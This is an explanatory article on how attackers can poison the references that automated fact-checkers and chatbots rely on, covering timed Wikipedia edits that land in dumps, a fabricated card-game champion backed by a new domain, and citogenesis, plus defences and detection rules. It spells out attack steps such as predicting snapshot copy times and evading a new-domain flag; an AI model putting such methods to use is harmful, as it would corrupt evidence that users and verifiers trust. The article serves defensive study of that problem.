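# Poisoning the trusted sources that automated fact-checkers rely on

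## How an automated fact-checker depends on its references

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true by comparing it with published evidence. Researchers first proposed it as an aid for journalists, who have more claims to check than they have time for. The general public now uses it too. On the social network X, people reply to a post to ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the post is true, and Grok typically answers within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

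AI assistants can also run such checks before they store a fact or repeat it to a user. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that they need to, because a web page can mislead an assistant with an ordinary lie and no hidden command. He gave 19 language models 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a manipulative document, and counted how often each model passed the content on. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 90% of cases unaided and in 45% when it also received a fact-check, an improvement that depends on the fact-check being sound.

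A verifier is a program that does this checking, and a reference is any source whose content it treats as evidence. Apart from what its language model retained from training, a verifier relies entirely on its references. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a paper on a verifier that searches the live web, reports that on one set of real-world claims, the model GPT-4o reached the right verdict 53.2% of the time with no evidence. InFact, a verifier built on the same model, reached 72.4% using saved web pages. InFact also has better procedures, so the pages don't account for the whole gap. Still, anyone who can alter the pages has a way to change the verdict.

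### From candidate entry to verdict

Suppose an assistant for lorry drivers keeps a knowledge base about roads, and somebody proposes a new entry: "Mill Lane bridge reopened in 2019 and carries vehicles of up to 18 tonnes." (The bridge is invented for this example.) A current verifier starts by splitting the entry into parts it can check separately, here the date and the weight limit. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that work this way. InFact writes a list of sub-questions and answers them in turn, while DEFAME revises its searches as evidence comes in.

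The remaining steps are easiest to see in an older and weaker program, the baseline that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, built to accompany their collection of test claims. It works as follows:

1. The program sends Google the main words of the claim, along with questions that a language model has generated from it.
2. It gathers the pages near the top of the results, ranks their sentences by how well the words match the claim, and keeps the best 100.
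3. A model picks the three most relevant sentences.
4. Another model labels each of the three as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant.
5. A fixed rule turns the labels into a verdict. Only supporting evidence gives "supported", only refuting evidence gives "refuted", a mixture gives "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", and anything else gives "not enough evidence".

In the weight limit example, the council's notice gives 7.5 tonnes and a false page gives 18. If a sentence from each reaches the last step, the rule returns "conflicting" and a cautious assistant leaves the entry out. If the search misses the council's notice, or all three sentences come from the false page, the rule returns "supported" and the entry goes in. An attacker only has to supply the sentences that reach step four, even if most other pages about Mill Lane bridge are accurate. Many newer verifiers use a large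 language model instead of a fixed rule for the final judgement, but the model still works from whatever the search returned.

A verifier can also abstain by returning "not verified" instead of accepting or rejecting the claim. Grok rarely does. Wack and Warren found that, of 24,439 posts that users had questioned, it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and abstained on 2.1%. A reader on X may prefer an answer to none, but in a knowledge base a missing entry usually does less damage than a false one.

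The damage lasts because once the bridge entry is in the knowledge base, the assistant answers drivers from it and does not search again. Even if somebody corrects the false page an hour later, the entry will still list 18 tonnes until a person or a program rechecks it.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, is a public example of a knowledge base in which a language model decides what to include. Grok writes the articles and approves or rejects the edits that readers propose. According to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Grok accepted 70% of human suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no edit accepted or rejected after late April 2026, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting in August. They also compared archived copies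 of about 480 pages from before and after reviews stopped and found no changes to the text. The SpaceX page still didn't mention the company's June stock-market listing.

Reviews resumed around the end of September, according to the Turkish news site Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, though Grok had last checked the Honolulu article's sources about seven months earlier. None of this was an attack, but any error that had passed review by April stood for five months, often under the label "Fact-checked by Grok", on a site whose sourcing the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had found error-prone wherever it departed from Wikipedia's. Such errors also spread. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems.

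### Three kinds of reference

The simplest reference is a copy of Wikipedia. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of 185,445 short claims based on Wikipedia as it stood in June 2017. Annotators wrote the claims by extracting facts from articles and altering many of them. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", judging only from selected sentences. They were not supposed to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. A "supported" label therefore means that Wikipedia supported the claim on a particular date, and the benchmark does not test whether Wikipedia was right. A verifier that uses a fixed copy like this, called a snapshot, is not affected by later changes to the live site.

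With live search, by contrast, the reference is the whole indexed web. AVeriTeC, the collection behind the baseline described above, contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Its evidence comes largely from documents those organisations had linked and from Google Search, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that its labels "relate only to the evidence recovered by annotators". For a 2024 competition, the organisers saved the search results, about 955 documents per claim, so that teams could compete without paying for searches. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of the teams that described their systems still searched Google live, while the rest used the saved snapshot.

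People routinely use Grok on X to check claims, but outsiders can see little of what it relies on. In Wack and Warren's sample from January and February 2026, 30.4% of its answers named or linked to a source, 59.8% referred only to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations that covers far more than fact-checks, Grok's answers cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times.

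X has also tried an approach with more safeguards. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes a language-model system that wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts over three months for Community Notes, which publishes a note only after users with differing views have rated it helpful.

An allowlist is a list of sites or domains from which a verifier accepts evidence. Few public tests cover verifiers that rely strictly on such a list. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* comes closest. It tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated, and the models did poorly on their own but better with evidence chosen for them. This result somewhat overstates the benefit of an allowlist, because a page on an approved site may never have been checked by anyone.

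### Four questions to ask of any reference

Who can tamper with a fact-checker's references depends on where they come from. FEVER uses a saved copy of Wikipedia, whose articles almost anyone could edit until the copy was made. Live search can return text from anyone with a website or an account on someone else's. In AVeriTeC's saved store, the most common domain was a US government library of biomedical research, followed by Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Quora, all ahead of the *New York Times* and CNN. An allowlist reduces the number of people who can add text, but they still include anyone with an account on an approved site and whoever controls its domain name.

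A false version on a live page stays until somebody notices and corrects it, but in a snapshot it stays for as long as people use the snapshot, which can be years. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) still counts FEVER among the most widely studied benchmarks, eight years after its Wikipedia copy was made.

*Which version does the verifier read?* It may differ from the one a human reviewer saw. AVeriTeC's annotators could search only for pages published before the claim, but the filter relied on Google's estimate of each page's date, and a page with an old date may contain newer wording. The pages the annotators chose are safer because the project saved copies in the Internet Archive. Errors in text extraction can also change what the verifier reads. One team in the 2024 competition found that, for 297 of 500 development claims, the text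 extracted from at least one key document was faulty. An attacker who edits Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot exploits this weakness together with the one raised by the previous question.

Verifiers differ in how much weight they give a reference. FEVER's verifiers have a single reference and rely on it entirely. The AVeriTeC baseline applies its rule to three sentences regardless of their source, so a forum post can cancel out a government notice. For AVeriTeC's human annotators, the project flagged search results from known sources of misinformation. Annotators could still use those results, because pointing out that a claim comes from a disreputable site is a legitimate way to check it, and 85 answers in the collection rest on a flagged source. The weight given to a source seems to matter a great deal. In Schlichtkrull's test, a warning about the source protected all 19 models better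 than a fact-check of the content did, and it brought GPT-4.1 down from 90% to 25%.

### What experiments measure

Studies of poisoned references report success in several senses, and the differences are large enough to change what a result means. There are four outcomes to keep apart:

- **Retrieved:** the false page is among the material that the search hands to the model.
- **Cited:** the answer links to the page or names it.
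- **Repeated:** the answer passes the false statement on to the user.
- **Verdict changed:** the verifier accepts a false claim or rejects a true one because of the page.

An automated fact-checker's answer can cite a page to dispute it, and Grok's tendency to leave its sources unnamed suggests that an answer can also repeat a page without citing it. Retrieval alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. In laboratory attacks on InFact and DEFAME, He and colleagues found that one method of writing false evidence succeeded more often than another even when the search retrieved both equally well. A verifier can also reach the right verdict without the right evidence. The best early system on FEVER labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to produce correct evidence for claims that required it.

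Most field experiments, which put false material on the real web, test AI search tools, which answer open questions from search results. These experiments mainly show whether a tool cited or repeated something. A verifier starts from a specific claim, may look for evidence against it, and can abstain. One example, from He and colleagues, is a letter in which the actor Sean Connery supposedly refused to appear in an Apple advertisement. A planted statement that Connery wrote the letter would do little harm to a verifier that also checks where the story first appeared, because that was a satirical website. Applying search-tool results to verifiers is therefore an inference. I would trust it most where both depend on similar searches and few other pages address the point, since extra questions help little if the only available answers are false.

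The attacker assumed throughout can change public sources but not the verifier. They can edit a wiki, post on a forum, put up a website or buy a lapsed domain name, and can question the verifier and study its answers like any other user. They cannot change the model, its instructions, the allowlist or the saved copies, although a snapshot may capture something they published beforehand. The study by He and colleagues makes much the same assumptions, but inserts false evidence directly into the verifier's collection, so the attack doesn't depend on getting a page into the search results. The false material considered here contains no hidden instructions to the model, and the claim is not worded to trick the verifier. This excludes most of the attacks in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 38 of which target the claim and 13 the evidence.

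The attacker can also propose the candidate entry. The person who suggests the 18-tonne limit for Mill Lane bridge may have written the page that supports it. If so, they will naturally have picked a bridge that few other pages mention.

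## Timed edits that end up in Wikipedia snapshots

Almost anyone can put a false statement into a Wikipedia article, but volunteer editors often remove it within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. An attacker who knows when the snapshot will copy the article has a much better chance. They can make the edit just before then, and the snapshot will keep the false text even after editors correct the live page. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this frontrunning.

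Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling its live pages in bulk. Instead, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps. A verifier that keeps its own copy of Wikipedia would normally start from a dump. Carlini and colleagues studied the use of dumps to train language models and did not test any verifier, but their findings on how false text gets into a dump apply to both uses because the file is the same.

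### Predicting when the copying reaches an article

In 2022 Wikimedia started a snapshot of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the run took nearly a day. An edit to one article could therefore get into the snapshot while an earlier edit to another missed it, so an attacker needed to know when the target article would be copied, not only the date of the snapshot.

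Two things made that time predictable. Wikimedia published live progress reports that gave the start of each run, and the programs worked at almost the same pace every time. An article that they reached six hours into one run would come up about six hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues write this as:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

- t_i is the time at which the coming snapshot will copy article i.
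- t_0 is the time at which the coming snapshot starts.
- t_i,prev is the time at which the previous snapshot copied article i.
- t_0,prev is the time at which the previous snapshot started.

Suppose Wikipedia had an article on Mill Lane bridge, the invented bridge with a 7.5-tonne limit. The previous snapshot started at 08:00 and copied the article 6 hours and 20 minutes later, at 14:20. If the next snapshot starts at 08:10, it should reach the article at about 14:30. An attacker changes the limit in the article to 18 tonnes shortly before then. An editor may correct it at 15:00, but if the snapshot ran as expected, it already contains the wrong figure.

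Wikimedia published the time each snapshot started but not the time it copied each article. Carlini and colleagues worked that out for the previous snapshot from the exact edit times in Wikipedia's public edit history. Each article was copied after the last edit that appears in that snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. These two edits are often several days apart, because most articles don't change often.

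Because the program copies articles in a fixed order, edits to nearby articles narrow the gap. Suppose an article just ahead of the bridge article in the same block has an edit from 14:05 that made it into the snapshot. The program copied that article after 14:05 and the bridge article later still. Suppose also that an article just behind the bridge article has an edit from 14:40 that missed the snapshot. The program had copied both by then, so it copied the bridge article between 14:05 and 14:40. The researchers found such intervals for all the articles in a block and fitted a straight line through them to estimate when each article was copied.

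The true copying time could differ from that estimate by at most 27 minutes on average. Projecting from one snapshot to the next usually added an error of roughly 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimate that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the true copying time on average. They also noticed that the runs got slightly faster from one snapshot to the next, so the formula tended to give a time that was a little too late, and an attacker would have had to edit earlier to compensate.

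### How long a false edit lasts

An hour's uncertainty matters only if editors usually correct false edits faster than that. Planting false edits and timing their correction would have been the most accurate way to find out, but Carlini and colleagues thought this unethical and made no edits. Instead, they searched the comments editors left on every edit to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for words that mark a reversion, such as "revert" or "rv". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it and measured the time between the two.

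| Time after the edit | Share of reversions that take longer |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

Editors catch half of these edits almost at once, but those they miss tend to last. Going by these figures, an edit that has survived for half an hour has about a 90% chance of surviving the next half hour. Rough timing is therefore good enough, because an attacker who edits an hour before the snapshot instead of half an hour before is only slightly less likely to get the edit into it.

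The true times are probably longer. When the false text came from an older edit, the method still counts only from the most recent one. It also leaves out false edits that nobody has reverted, including those that survive for months. The sample covers all kinds of reversions, many presumably of obvious vandalism. I expect a changed weight limit on a minor bridge to last longer than a page full of insults, because it looks like an ordinary update, but the study did not separate the two kinds of edit.

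### The estimate of 6.5%

A timed edit can fail in two ways. If the attacker makes it too late, the snapshot has already copied the article. If the attacker makes it too early, an editor may revert it before the copying happens. Editing earlier reduces the first risk and increases the second, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the best compromise. They shifted every edit by the same amount, a, from its predicted copying time and calculated the share of edits that would succeed:

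A(a) = average over all articles of [1 − R_i(a)] × [1 − L_i(a)]

R_i(a) is the probability that editors revert the edit before the latest time the snapshot could have copied article i. L_i(a) is 1 if the edit comes after the earliest time the snapshot could have copied article i, and 0 otherwise.

In the bridge example, the predicted time was 14:30. Suppose the edit history later shows that the snapshot copied the article sometime between 14:05 and 14:35. An edit made 20 minutes before the predicted time, at 14:10, counts as a failure because the snapshot might already have copied the article. An edit made 40 minutes before, at 13:50, is early enough, but it has to last 45 minutes, until 14:35. About a third of reversions take longer than that, so the article adds about 0.33 to the average.

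With the best value of a, the average over the English Wikipedia was 0.065, or 6.5% of articles. This is much lower than the 32% of reversions that take over an hour, partly because the calculation is conservative. When the edit history only narrows the copying time to a wide interval, an edit counts only if it was made before the interval began and survived until it ended. Many edits excluded by this rule would have ended up in the snapshot.

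But Carlini and colleagues did not expect anyone to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. To reach that figure, an attacker would have to make a false edit to every article, or millions of edits in about a day. Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and blocks the IP addresses of abusers. The researchers also chose the best value of a with hindsight, though they thought an attacker could get close to it by studying more past snapshots. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference still wanted more discussion of whether large-scale poisoning would remain feasible.

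These objections carry less weight when the target is a verifier. Poisoning a model's training requires a certain quantity of bad data, and Carlini and colleagues point out that 6.5% is far more than earlier attacks needed, often about 0.01%. An attacker who wants a verifier to accept 18 tonnes needs only one sentence in one article. A single edit won't exceed any limit on editing speed, and the attacker can choose an article few people watch. The estimate also allows for only one attempt per article, but an attacker with a single target can restore the edit after each reversion or try again at the next snapshot.

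However, the 6.5% measures only whether false text gets into the snapshot. A verifier still has to retrieve that text and accept it, which is most likely when Wikipedia is its only reference.

### Wikipedias in other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The share of articles that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

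The main reason is that attackers can time their edits more accurately, not that editors correct them more slowly. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, which leaves less room for timing error within a run. It also changes less between snapshots, so the pace of copying stays steadier. Some of the larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had results close to those for English.

These estimates are rougher than the English one. To find reversions in each language, the researchers collected words that roughly meant "revert" or "undo" and checked samples of the comments containing them, but none of the researchers was an active contributor to any Wikipedia. The lowest results may also reflect the method more than actual safety. In Slovak and Slovenian, for instance, edits are so infrequent that the copying times remain very uncertain, and the calculation counts uncertainty as failure,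 so an attacker might do better there than estimated.

For a verifier working in a smaller language, Wikipedia may also be one of the few references on a subject. Fewer other sources would then be available to contradict a false statement in the snapshot.

### Copying articles in random order

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. One is for Wikimedia to copy articles in random order over a long enough period. An attacker would still know the day of the snapshot but not the hour at which a given article is copied, and would have to keep the false text in place for the whole run to be sure of getting it into the snapshot.

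They estimate that editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the run lasts 24 hours and an article is equally likely to be copied at any time, the chance that it is copied within those 2.5 hours is 2.5/24, or about 10%. The other 90% or so of articles would be copied without the vandalism.

Random order cuts the risk by about two-thirds, from roughly 32% to 10%. The 32% is the share of reversions that take over an hour, which is roughly the chance of success for an attacker who edits an hour before the copying. It is a fairer baseline than the 6.5% estimate for no defence, which is deliberately low because it counts only certain successes. The 10% assumes a typical edit and makes no such allowance.

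Reversion times vary widely between articles around the 2.5-hour average. If one reversion in ten takes more than a day, those slow cases alone contribute at least 2.4 hours to the average. Most false edits disappear far sooner than 2.5 hours, and a few last far longer. On a quiet article where an error typically stands for 12 hours, random order would protect against only half of attempts, and where it stands for more than a day, random order would give no protection. Attackers can choose which articles to edit, so they would target the ones where errors last longest.

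Repeated edits weaken the defence further, because the 90% figure is for an attacker who gives up after the first reversion. Somebody with several accounts could restore the false text each time. Five edits that lasted 2.5 hours each would cover 12.5 of the 24 hours, slightly more than half. Editors would probably notice the pattern, though, and react faster or lock the page.

### Holding the snapshot for a day

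The other defence is to delay publication. Wikimedia would copy the articles in the usual order, hold the snapshot for about a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made to the live pages in the meantime. If Wikimedia copied the bridge article with the 18-tonne figure at 14:30 and an established editor restored 7.5 tonnes at 17:00, the published snapshot would contain the 7.5-tonne figure.

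Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening this waiting period from 5 minutes to a day would raise the share of reversions it catches from 50% to 90%. The corrections have to come from trusted editors, because otherwise attackers could use the waiting period to delete accurate text or undo a correction just before publication.

I think this is the better of the two defences. It works even if the attacker knows exactly when the copying happens. Restoring the false text after the copying achieves nothing, because only trusted editors' later changes go into the snapshot. The drawback is that the snapshot is a day older when it comes out, which hardly matters for a file people use for months.

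The delay works only if somebody notices the error within the day. Quiet articles and languages with few experienced editors are weak points here too. The delay also doesn't help against a false statement that looks right to everyone who reads it. The researchers suggest that attackers might make small changes over a long period that human reviewers would accept as valid. A cryptographic hash, a short value that changes whenever a file does, would not help either, since it would match the poisoned snapshot.

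### What Wikimedia does now

Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to Wikimedia researchers, who acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The team later sent them the two proposals. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of the system that produces its snapshots, but it gives other reasons for doing so. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes the project as a way to guarantee a level of service and to switch off the old export.

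Wikimedia (2026) decided on 12 January to publish the new exports beside the old ones and to produce both only once a month. The mid-month run due on 20 January never started, and some users complained that nobody had warned them. According to Wikimedia's *SQL metadata files problem*, the accompanying database tables, such as the lists of pages and categories, now also come out only on the 1st, instead of on the 1st and the 20th.

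A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances, but the dates are as predictable as before. A false statement that gets in also stays in the newest snapshot for about a month, rather than the previous 11 to 19 days.

Wikimedia has also changed how it copies the text. *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* describes programs that read the text from a large internal table instead of collecting it from the live site article by article. In one run, a full export of the English Wikipedia with all its past revisions took about 26 hours. For the export of current text, Wikimedia uses a table of every page's latest revision, which it updates daily (*Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*).

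This probably makes the 2023 formula obsolete for the new files. If the text comes from a table, the time that matters may be when the table last took in changes before the export began, rather than when the export reaches a particular article. If the table takes in all pages at about the same time, an attacker would need to find only that one time, which could make frontrunning easier than it was. An outsider could estimate it much as before, by comparing a published export with the edit history. But no one seems to have published a study of this, and the details of the daily update may make it harder than it sounds.

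The table may also introduce errors. Wikimedia fills it from a stream of notices about page changes and checks the result against the live database. Wikimedia's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists the accuracy of these checks among the known problems, and someone in the same discussion asks whether notices of deleted pages are missing. If they are, an export could still include an article that editors had deleted as a hoax, and an attacker wouldn't need to time the edit carefully. The discussion doesn't establish that this has happened.

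Wikimedia is retiring two of the old text files but has no plan to remove a third, pages-articles, which contains articles, templates and some other pages. The timing formula might still work for that file, but Wikimedia has moved the old export to new scheduling software since the study, so the pace and order of copying may have changed there too.

Wikimedia's descriptions of the new system mention neither of the two proposed defences, a random copying order and a waiting period for trusted corrections, and Wikimedia does not appear to have announced either elsewhere. Its original plan, *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, allows a delay of up to two days before the files come out. This resembles the proposed waiting period, but it would help only if Wikimedia used the time to apply corrections, and the plan does not provide for that.

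Instead of the monthly files, verifiers can use Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service listed on Wikimedia's downloads page that offers regularly updated copies and can supply individual articles on request. Fetching an article at the moment of the check avoids old errors that editors have since corrected, but an attacker who can also propose the claim no longer needs to predict when a snapshot will be taken. They can change the bridge's weight limit, submit the 18-tonne entry straight away and have the verifier read the article a minute later. About half of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues measured took longer than five minutes, which would be enough time. A verifier that used last month's snapshot would not be affected by the edit.

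## A false Wikipedia entry and the website made to support it

An attacker who picks an article that gets little attention doesn't have to time the edit. Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security, says he put a false paragraph into Wikipedia in early 2025 and that it was still there when he published his account in 2026. If so, every snapshot Wikimedia took of the article during that time would have contained it. He had also made a website to support the paragraph.

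### An invented champion

6 Nimmt! is a German card game from 1994, published by AMIGO. Stoner chose it because he believed that it had no world championship, so he would not be contradicting a known fact. He also guessed that only about ten useful pages on the whole internet would bear on the question of who the champion was. He then did three things:

1. He registered the domain 6nimmt.com for about $12.
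2. He posted a press release there, written by a language model, announcing that he had won the world title. In his story, he beat players from more than twenty countries in Munich in January 2025.
3. He added a paragraph about the championship to Wikipedia's article on the game, with 6nimmt.com as its only citation.

The work took about twenty minutes. Stoner then asked several chatbots who the 6 Nimmt! world champion was. He reports that they named him, and he shows screenshots of their answers. He adds that the paragraph disappeared from Wikipedia within minutes of his publishing the post.

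All of these dates come from Stoner. In his account, he doesn't give the exact day of the edit or say how long he waited before questioning the chatbots. The wait matters because it is a worse mistake for a chatbot to repeat a website registered a week ago than a paragraph that has been on Wikipedia for a year.

### Two pages with one origin

A chatbot that searched for the champion could find both the Wikipedia paragraph and the press release. They agreed, and one cited the other. Tracing each back to its origin gives:

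- Chatbot's answer → Wikipedia paragraph → press release on 6nimmt.com → Stoner
- Chatbot's answer → press release on 6nimmt.com → Stoner

Both pages trace back to the same person, so the website adds no evidence for the Wikipedia entry. Stoner calls this a circular citation, but it isn't strictly circular, because Wikipedia cited the website and the website cited nothing.

The simple AVeriTeC program described earlier would probably have returned "supported", because all three of its sentences could have come from these two pages. Requiring two different websites to agree would not have changed the verdict.

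To find the problem, a verifier has to open the footnote and check what the cited page relies on. The press release named no outside source. A tournament with players from over twenty countries should also have left other traces, such as a results page or a post by a losing player. Their absence is a reason for doubt, but a weak one for a minor card game, since real events in small hobbies often leave few traces too.

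Wikipedia's rules already discourage such citations. Editors are supposed to use sources with a reputation for checking facts, and the rules mostly exclude self-published websites. But there is an exception for uncontroversial statements that an organisation publishes about itself, and a site that looked like the championship's official home might seem to qualify unless an editor doubted that the organisation existed. Stoner argues that the policy has to adapt to press releases that anyone can generate in seconds.

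### When the press copies Wikipedia

Sourcing becomes circular when a news outlet copies a false statement from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites the outlet. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

A well-known case comes from Germany. In February 2009 Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a nobleman with about ten first names, was about to become economics minister. An anonymous person added an eleventh, Wilhelm, to his entry in the German Wikipedia. Several news outlets copied the list, including the tabloid *Bild* and the news site Spiegel Online. When Wikipedia editors questioned the extra name, somebody cited Spiegel Online as proof. The hoaxer then explained the trick on BILDblog, a site that monitors the German press. The chain was:

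- Wikipedia's list of names → Spiegel Online → an earlier revision of the same list → the anonymous editor

Stoner had to make his own supporting source, whereas the Guttenberg hoaxer got one from journalists who had no part in the deception. That source is harder for a verifier to dismiss, because Spiegel Online is an established news site with editors and would appear on many allowlists. Wikipedia's edit history can reveal the circular sourcing, since it shows that the name was in the article before the news report came out. But a verifier that reads only the current article and the page it cites will see a well-sourced statement.

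### How strong the evidence is

Stoner's test has one author, one invented fact and a handful of questions, and he doesn't say how often he repeated them. It also has no control. He could have asked the questions before he planted anything, again with only the website in place, and again after the Wikipedia edit. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell how much the edit contributed.

The website might have been enough without the Wikipedia edit. In September 2024, the software developer Simon Willison named a whale in a Californian harbour Teresa T, using only a blog post and a video caption. By his account, chatbots with web search repeated the name for a few weeks. Willison's blog was already well known, unlike Stoner's newly registered domain, so the Wikipedia edit may still have helped Stoner, perhaps mainly by helping search engines find the new site.

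Published stories of this kind also tend to be about successes, because people whose hoaxes are quickly removed are unlikely to write about them. Nobody can simply repeat the test, because the search results now include the exposure of the hoax. One reader who asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the question after publication reported that the model found Stoner's post and flagged a possible hoax.

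The chatbots *repeated* a false statement, in the sense introduced earlier, but Stoner didn't ask any program to check one. His question also assumed that a champion existed, whereas a verifier might have looked for evidence that the championship had taken place.

Such a search could have shown that AMIGO, the game's publisher, had announced its own world championship, which Stoner seems to have missed. In *Kartenspielfans aufgepasst!* (2024), a notice from February of that year, AMIGO promised to invite the German 6 Nimmt! champion to the world championships in Stuttgart in November. AMIGO's *Neuheitenblatt Herbst 2024* (2024) describes the event as the first for the game. Neither notice rules out a separate tournament in Munich two months later, but a careful verifier would have had reason to check why the publisher's championship had a different place and date, and to abstain until it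 found out.

They probably wouldn't have changed the AVeriTeC program's verdict. A sentence about Stuttgart doesn't refute a sentence about Munich, so the program would have labelled it irrelevant and still returned "supported".

Stoner's own post is an unreliable reference on whether a 6 Nimmt! world championship exists. It states that there is none, and at least one news report on the experiment repeated that there is no champion. If the Stuttgart tournament went ahead as planned, a verifier that relied on these accounts would reject a true claim about who won.

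### How long hoaxes usually last

It is unusual for a Wikipedia hoax to last more than a year. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied roughly 20,000 hoax articles, meaning whole articles about things that don't exist. Editors flagged about nine in ten within an hour, and only about one in a hundred lasted more than a year. These figures cover only hoaxes that somebody eventually found.

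They are also probably too optimistic for a case like Stoner's. Volunteers on the English Wikipedia systematically review new articles, and the site asks search engines not to list a new article until a reviewer has approved it or about three months have passed. A new paragraph in an old article doesn't go through this review.

An experiment by the philosopher P. D. Magnus is closer to what Stoner did. For *Early Response to False Claims in Wikipedia* (2008), he inserted 36 small false statements into articles about philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, a much lower rate than for whole articles, though the sample is small and old. Magnus then removed the rest, so the experiment can't show how many would have lasted a year. The reversion times in the previous section can't show this either, because they leave out edits that nobody has reverted.

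Close reading does not reliably identify the surviving hoaxes. When Kumar and colleagues asked people to tell hoax articles from genuine ones, participants were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. A program that also considered who had created the article and how other articles linked to it did considerably better.

### Wikipedia's own checks

The English Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on people to check them afterwards. Volunteers called recent-change patrollers watch a running list of new edits, and any registered editor can follow chosen articles on a personal watchlist, but nobody is responsible for checking any particular edit. If no patroller opened Stoner's footnote in the first hours, his paragraph dropped down the list, and its removal then depended on someone who knew the game or followed the article.

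Administrators can turn on a setting called pending changes for articles that attract repeated vandalism. Edits by new or unregistered users then stay hidden from ordinary readers until a reviewer accepts them. A quiet article about a card game is unlikely to need it. Even if the setting had been on, reviewers look mainly for vandalism, libel and copied text, and don't have to confirm that a statement is true.

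The German Wikipedia has applied a similar rule to nearly all of its articles since 2008. Readers who aren't logged in normally see the last reviewed version, and a newcomer's edit waits until an experienced editor approves it. Stoner's paragraph would have had the best chance of meeting a sceptical reader there, especially as AMIGO announces its tournaments in German. But reviewers there also look mainly for obvious vandalism, and a tidy tournament result with a footnote doesn't look like that. A verifier benefits from this check only if it requests the reviewed version of an article instead of the newest one.

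Wikimedia also runs models that estimate how likely editors are to revert an edit, based on signals such as how much text and how many references it adds and how experienced its author is. On the English Wikipedia, a volunteer-run program called ClueBot NG automatically undoes edits that it rates as very likely vandalism. These tools are good at finding insults and deleted paragraphs. Stoner's edit probably received a low risk score because it added clean prose and a reference, as good edits do. The tools don't visit the cited website to judge whether it is genuine.

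None of these checks would reliably have stopped the edit, though a person who opened 6nimmt.com and wondered who ran it would have been the most likely to do so.

### New domains as a warning sign

Stoner proposes automating part of that suspicion. His rule flags Wikipedia text that was added within the last N days and cites only one outside source, on a domain registered within the same period. He suggests it mainly for filtering training data for models, but a verifier could apply it as well. The article's edit history shows when the text was added, and public registration records usually show when the domain was registered.

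As worded, the rule stops working too soon. With N set to 30, it would have flagged Stoner's paragraph for a month and then ignored it for the rest of its life, including any day in 2026 when a chatbot might have read it. A better version compares the two dates with each other instead of with today's date:

0 ≤ t_edit − t_domain ≤ N

Here t_edit is the day someone added the citation, and t_domain is the day someone registered the domain. The difference between them doesn't depend on how long the paragraph survives.

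The rule would also flag many honest edits. New festivals, films, companies and research projects often register a domain shortly before anyone writes about them, and their own website may be the only source at first. If the council had launched a website for the reopening of Mill Lane bridge and a local editor had cited it the same week, the edit would have fitted the pattern. Stoner gives no figures on how often this happens. If 50 of 1,000 flagged edits were fabrications, deleting them all would remove 950 honest contributions, which Wikipedia could hardly accept. A verifier can tolerate more false alarms, because it only has to abstain until it finds another source. But since many flagged edits may be honest, it shouldn't treat the flag as evidence that a claim is false.

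Attackers can easily avoid the flag. They can register the domain and wait N days before editing, add a second citation to a genuine page that mentions the game but not the championship, or publish the press release on a free blogging service whose domain is many years old. The rule also lacks data for some domains, because some registries, including the one for German .de addresses, don't publish when a domain was first registered.

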